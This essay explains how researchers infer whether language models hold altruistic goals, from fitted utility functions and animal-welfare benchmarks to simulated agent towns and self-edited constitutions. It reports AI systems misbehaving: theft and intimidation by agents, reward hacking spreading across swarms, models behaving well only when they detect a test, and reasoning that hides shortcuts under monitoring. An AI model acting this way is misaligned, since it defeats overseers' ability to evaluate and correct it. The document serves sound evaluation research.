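Once an altruistic agent stops asking for approval, people lose the chance to correct it, so they have good reason to find out what it wants before then. Freeman, Hibbard and Oesterheld each proposed a utility function that people could read. Developers of a large language model, by contrast, train it on an enormous amount of text, then on examples of good behaviour and on written principles. This produces billions of unlabelled numbers rather than a readable utility function, so anyone who wants to know whether the model cares about sentient beings has to infer it from the model's choices.

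### From choices to a utility function

The procedure resembles the one for ranking three holidays, on a much larger scale:

1. Describe several hundred outcomes that differ in who fares well and by how much. Vary details that should not matter to an altruist too, such as who gets the credit.
2. Ask the model to choose between pairs of them, repeating each question with the options swapped.
3. Fit the utility function that best predicts the answers.
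4. Check that the choices contain few circles, and that the model values a gamble at roughly its expected utility.
5. Calculate how much of one being's welfare the model would give up for another's.
6. Give the model tasks in which it can act, and see whether it acts on the same function.
7. Repeat all of this after every modification.

The varied details in step 1 test whether a model's preferences fit the definition of an altruistic function, which must give the same number to any two outcomes that contain the same welfare. Suppose a village gets clean water in both outcomes, but in the first the AI system that designed the pump keeps running, and in the second an equally good system replaces it. A model that consistently prefers the first outcome values something besides the villagers' welfare. The model could still be impartial if the system has experiences and would be worse off if replaced,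 but a purely other-regarding model should be indifferent to its own replacement.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, carried out much of this procedure. Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is then

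P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In an invented example, curing a child has a mean of 2, receiving a pet parrot has a mean of 1, and both variances are 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the cure 84 percent of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predictions come as close as possible to the observed answers. If no setting predicts them well, the model has no stable ranking to find.

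### What the fitted functions looked like

The researchers wrote 500 outcomes and asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models to compare them in pairs. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm chose the most informative ones.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, in less than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25 percent for random choices. A fitted utility function also predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and the value these models gave to a gamble was closer to its expected utility, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the value they gave to a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election was about the average of the values they gave to victories by individual candidates, weighted by each candidate's probability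 of winning.

Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that a model's consistent answers are more than a surface habit. A linear formula applied to a model's internal activity could predict its utilities, and for larger models it did so almost as well as the function fitted to their answers. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a Boston museum. The largest models named their own highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the function still doesn't explain many of the choices.

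So the larger models behaved, at least on paper, somewhat like the agents in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The contents of their functions were less reassuring than the form. To compare groups, the researchers asked about different quantities of each good, such as a number of lives saved in a country, and fitted a curve for each:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

An exchange rate is the ratio of quantities at which two curves reach the same height. For GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. It ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. In a comparison that measured well-being in years of healthy life, GPT-4o ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some people. If asked directly, it might deny preferring people from one country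 to people from another.

If these figures are right, GPT-4o's function was neither impartial nor other-regarding. The logarithm is also a problem, though it gets less attention than the national rankings. Under the total view, saving a hundred people is a hundred times as good as saving one, but on a logarithmic curve, going from 1 to 10 lives adds as much as going from 10 to 100. A model that applied such a curve to gambles would be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 1 or 100, even though the coin toss saves 50.5 people on average.

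### Doubts about the exchange rates

The researchers allowed only the answers "A" and "B", so a model that values two lives equally can show this only by splitting its answers evenly. Swapping the order of the options cancels out a habit of always picking the first, but any slight remaining tendency to favor one life appears in the utility function as a preference.

The arithmetic can then magnify a slight lean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model picks the Japanese life over the American one 55 percent of the time, and both variances are 1. The gap between the means is only about 0.18. If both utility curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^(gap/a). With a slope of 0.5, the rate is about 1.4 to 1. With a slope of 0.08, meaning the model's utility barely changes with the number of lives, the same lean gives a rate of more than 9 to 1. A rate of ten to one can therefore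 come from strong favouritism or from a faint lean in a model whose utility barely changes with quantity. These would need different repairs, and the ratio alone cannot distinguish them.

The prompt described the options as "observations about the state of the world", and the model had to say which implied state it would prefer. News that people in a poor country have survived may imply something about hospitals there, or about how many others were in danger. A model could therefore prefer one option because of what it implies, even if it valued the lives themselves equally.

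*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a more general reason for caution. It tested methods for measuring the cultural values of language models and found that the results changed a great deal with the format of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues did vary the order and framing of their questions and checked how sensitive their calculations were. Their finding that larger models are more consistent seems fairly reliable, because it appears in several independent measures. The specific exchange rates seem much less reliable, and they describe a model that is now several generations old.

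An easy improvement would be to offer "equally good" as a third answer and state everything relevant about the people involved. A preference that remained after both changes would be harder to explain away.

### How models treat animals

A model could treat all people equally and still ignore most sentient beings. Kanepajs, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?*, built a benchmark from 1,850 questions posted on Reddit and 2,500 synthetic ones, covering 50 kinds of animal and 50 scenarios. Other language models judged whether each answer was likely to increase or reduce harm to animals. The results differed significantly between models, between animals and between types of question. Using models as judges is a weakness because a judge may miss the same harms as the model it grades. The researchers corrected for judges favouring their own answers,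 but this would not remove a bias that every judge shares.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, asked models about statements that discount animals because of their species. The models reliably recognized such statements but rarely condemned them. They expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than human participants did, but were more likely to choose saving one human over several animals. When the researchers described a human and an animal as having equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for either species.

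Those choices do not show whether a model is impartial. Rethink Priorities' estimates of a chicken's welfare range, relative to a human's, run from 0.002 to 0.869. If each pain fell at the same point in the sufferer's range, a model that counted only welfare might treat relieving one person's pain as equal to relieving the pain of anywhere from one to 500 chickens. Nearly any number in that interval is defensible.

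The study also found that, when asked to write freely, the models often justified harm to farmed animals but refused to justify harm to other animals. This result is harder to defend, because a pig's capacity for pain does not depend on whether someone plans to eat it. An altruistic function could support different actions for farmed animals and pets, for instance because farming feeds people, but it could not give the same pain a different weight. The models were probably repeating the attitudes of the people who wrote their training text. Moret's worry about machines that inherit human indifference to animals applies directly to these models.

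### What companies ask their models to value

Developers have published aims other than pure altruism, so none of this means that they tried to build an altruist and failed. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in January 2026 that it would train Claude on an 84-page "constitution" intended to give it good judgment and an ethical character, instead of a hard-coded list of rules. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people it deals with and about the world, and to include the interests of non-human beings in what it weighs. But Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, not to undermine human oversight, even where Claude's own ethics might recommend doing so. This is close to the rule of accepting correction from overseers, which makes an agent safer but less than purely altruistic.

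OpenAI was more explicit about the difference in a March 2026 account of its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave. It wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's reason is that training a model to obey only the instructions OpenAI thinks are good for society would make the company the judge of morality for everyone.

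In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, so care for others applies largely within what people have asked for.

An ordinary request shows how far this is from an altruistic utility function. If someone asked for help choosing a $50 birthday present, an impartial altruist would notice that the money could relieve more suffering elsewhere and would try to redirect it, perhaps without admitting it if honesty would spoil the plan. A model that follows either document would help choose the present. Most people would prefer that model, which is sensible given how easily a designer can get the function wrong. But this means that such a model is working as intended when a tester finds it putting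 a user's wishes ahead of total welfare.

### Comparing answers with behaviour

Models answer even the museum question only in words. Emergence AI, a New York company, gave models more room to act by building five identical simulated towns, each with ten AI agents. *AI社会实验* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, describes the set-up. The agents had to earn a digital currency to avoid running out of energy and dying. They had more than 120 tools, including ones for violence and theft, and could vote to change the laws, though nothing forced them to obey. Four of the towns each ran on one family of models (Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok), and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four. The experiment lasted 15 days.

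| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 |
| GPT | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 |
| Grok | 0, all dead after 4 days | 183 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The GPT town would look almost as good as the Claude town if we counted only crimes. But its agents spent their time discussing how to cooperate, and they all starved because none of them earned anything. They might well have scored high on a questionnaire about values, which is a reason to test good will and competence together.

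With only one town of each kind, we can't tell how much of the result was luck. It is also unclear what an altruist should have done, because an agent that believed nobody in the town could feel anything could steal from its neighbours without expecting to reduce anyone's welfare. A better test would involve beings who clearly have welfare, but exposing them to an untested agent would be irresponsible. A compromise is to give agents ordinary work with small real stakes, such as dividing a modest charity budget, and compare their decisions with the function fitted to their answers.

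### Whether values last

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about changes to their own values. They took pairs of outcomes where a model preferred one to the other, sometimes strongly, and described a future in which that preference had reversed. Larger models tended to rate such futures lower when the reversal was more severe, as we would expect from the Gandhi argument for goal preservation. The researchers stress that this does not show models actively resisting change. The models would presumably be as attached to their national favouritism as to any better value.

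Training can still change those preferences. The same researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, whose profiles they drew from US census data. The model's political bias fell, including on questions outside the training set. This suggests that developers can repair a fitted utility function, but later training for another purpose could presumably shift it again. The assembly also represented only people, leaving out animals such as pigs.

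The way GPT-4o discounts the future raises a different problem, because it could make an agent's preferences reverse as time passes. When offered $1,000 immediately or a larger sum after 1 to 60 months, GPT-4o discounted hyperbolically, as people tend to, which means steeply at first and then more gently. Suppose, as an invented example, that an altruistic agent divides the value of a benefit t years away by 1 + t. It prefers 10 units of good today to 15 next year, since 15/2 is 7.5. But it prefers 15 units in eleven years to 10 in ten, since 15/12 is more than 10/11. Ten years from now it will prefer the 10 units, so it has a reason now to bind its later self, even though its utility function hasn't changed. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent avoids this because its discount factor is the same at every step. GPT-4o was choosing between sums of money, and it may not discount welfare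 the same way.

In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (2026), the computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam had AI models edit the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model tested added rules to make itself more honest, to protect people from harm more diligently, and to put the well-being of users and society above that of the company that made it. Naam calls the result surprisingly positive but also warns about loss of control.

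Every model made additions of this kind, which is encouraging, but the experiment does not yet show that an altruistic goal would survive self-improvement. Editing a document is a way of stating preferences, and a model that has learned what a good constitution looks like can write one whether or not it would follow it. The edits also changed the principles, so they are evidence about the direction of change, not about whether a model would keep a goal fixed. In addition, the phrase "users and society" may exclude all animals.

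The test would be much more informative if researchers also started some models from a deliberately selfish document, to see whether they move towards the same principles as the rest. It would also help to train a new model on each edited document, have that model edit the document in turn, and compare the tenth model's behaviour with the first's.

Agents can change without anyone editing or retraining them, because many now keep memories of earlier work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves by updating their model, memory, tools or way of organizing work. They found unintended harmful changes from all four kinds of update, even in agents built on leading models of the time. Safety sometimes declined as an agent accumulated memories, and agents introduced security flaws when they made and reused tools.

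An agent's behaviour also depends on the agents around it. In the mixed town, Claude agents that had committed no crimes when living only with other Claude agents began to steal and intimidate to survive. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, tested this kind of influence in 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. In the starkest comparison, Newsroom America reports, 94 percent of coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, against 4 percent of those that saw only legitimate work. Rejecting the colleague's shortcut did little to prevent this, and agents kept breaking the rules on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

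This is much stronger evidence than the evidence from the five towns, because the experimenters controlled what each agent saw and repeated the comparison thousands of times. An altruistic agent that copies whatever its colleagues get away with would be hard to rely on, even though cheating on a coding task is not the same as ceasing to care about others. Testing the agent alone would never reveal the problem.

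Testers also need many questions to detect small changes. Suppose a model picks the option with more welfare 95 percent of the time, and 93 percent of the time after an update. With 500 questions per version, that difference could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably takes about 2,200 questions per version. A tester who used 500 and compared each version only with the one before might pass ten such updates in a row, for a total drop of 20 points. Comparing every version with the original as well would reveal the drop.

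Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a system answers three thousand questions without a failure, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand. A system that makes a million changes to its own code would need a far lower rate.

Repeated tests show that a trait has changed, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. If the method works on large training runs, developers could remove the pressure weakening a model's concern for others while the model is still being trained.

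### When the model recognizes the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains why training may make this assumption false. In an invented example, an agent completes its task half the time if it obeys a safety rule and 90 percent of the time if it breaks the rule. It gets 1 point for success and loses 2 if it is caught. If the monitor catches one violation in ten, the agent averages 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points by breaking the rule and 0.5 by obeying it. Obeying scores higher only if the monitor catches more than one violation in five.

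In a safety test, where someone checks every step, the same violation earns 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. An agent that can tell the two situations apart does best by obeying in tests and breaking the rule at work. Baum argues that agents can learn to do this, and that further training may make them better at escaping the monitor.

Models have been able to distinguish tests from real conversations, imperfectly, for some time. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of both. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable, so it would be unwise to assume that they do worse.

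Passing a test is weaker evidence of altruism when a model may have recognized the test. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be an altruist, which always passes, or a pretender, which passes when it recognizes the test and fails when it doesn't. If the pretender recognizes half the tests, one pass raises the probability that the model is an altruist from 50 to 67 percent. If it recognizes 95 percent of them, one pass raises that probability only to 51 percent.

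Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help a tester catch a model that only pretends to have the goal. But Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that this reasoning can leave out what actually influenced an answer. Google has since described how training can make such omissions worse. In one small training run, which was not part of any model Google released, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

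Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unadmitted shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while admitted ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Counting only admissions would therefore have shown a 10 percent improvement. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in admissions. *Developing Gemini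 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A developer who wanted an altruistic model could easily make the same mistake by penalizing every selfish thought the model wrote down. The written reasoning would soon look altruistic whether or not the model was, so the developer would lose one of the few ways to find out.

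### Results that would count for and against

These results would support the claim that a model has an altruistic goal and keeps it:

- It rates outcomes with equal welfare as equal when the description changes only the nationality, species or owner of those affected, and when "equally good" is an available answer.
- It gives up credit, resources and its own continuation when others would gain more, in work that it cannot tell from ordinary use.
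- A measure taken from its internal activity predicts these choices, and altering that activity changes them.
- After many modifications, it still matches the original version on thousands of new questions, except where it has learned new facts about who can suffer.

These would count against it:

- It protects a dog from a pain that it would accept for a pig, with nobody else's welfare at stake.
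- It gives kind answers but lets others come to harm when helping them would cost it reward.
- It treats others worse after seeing colleagues do so and get away with it.
- Its written reasoning grows more caring while its actions stay the same or get worse.
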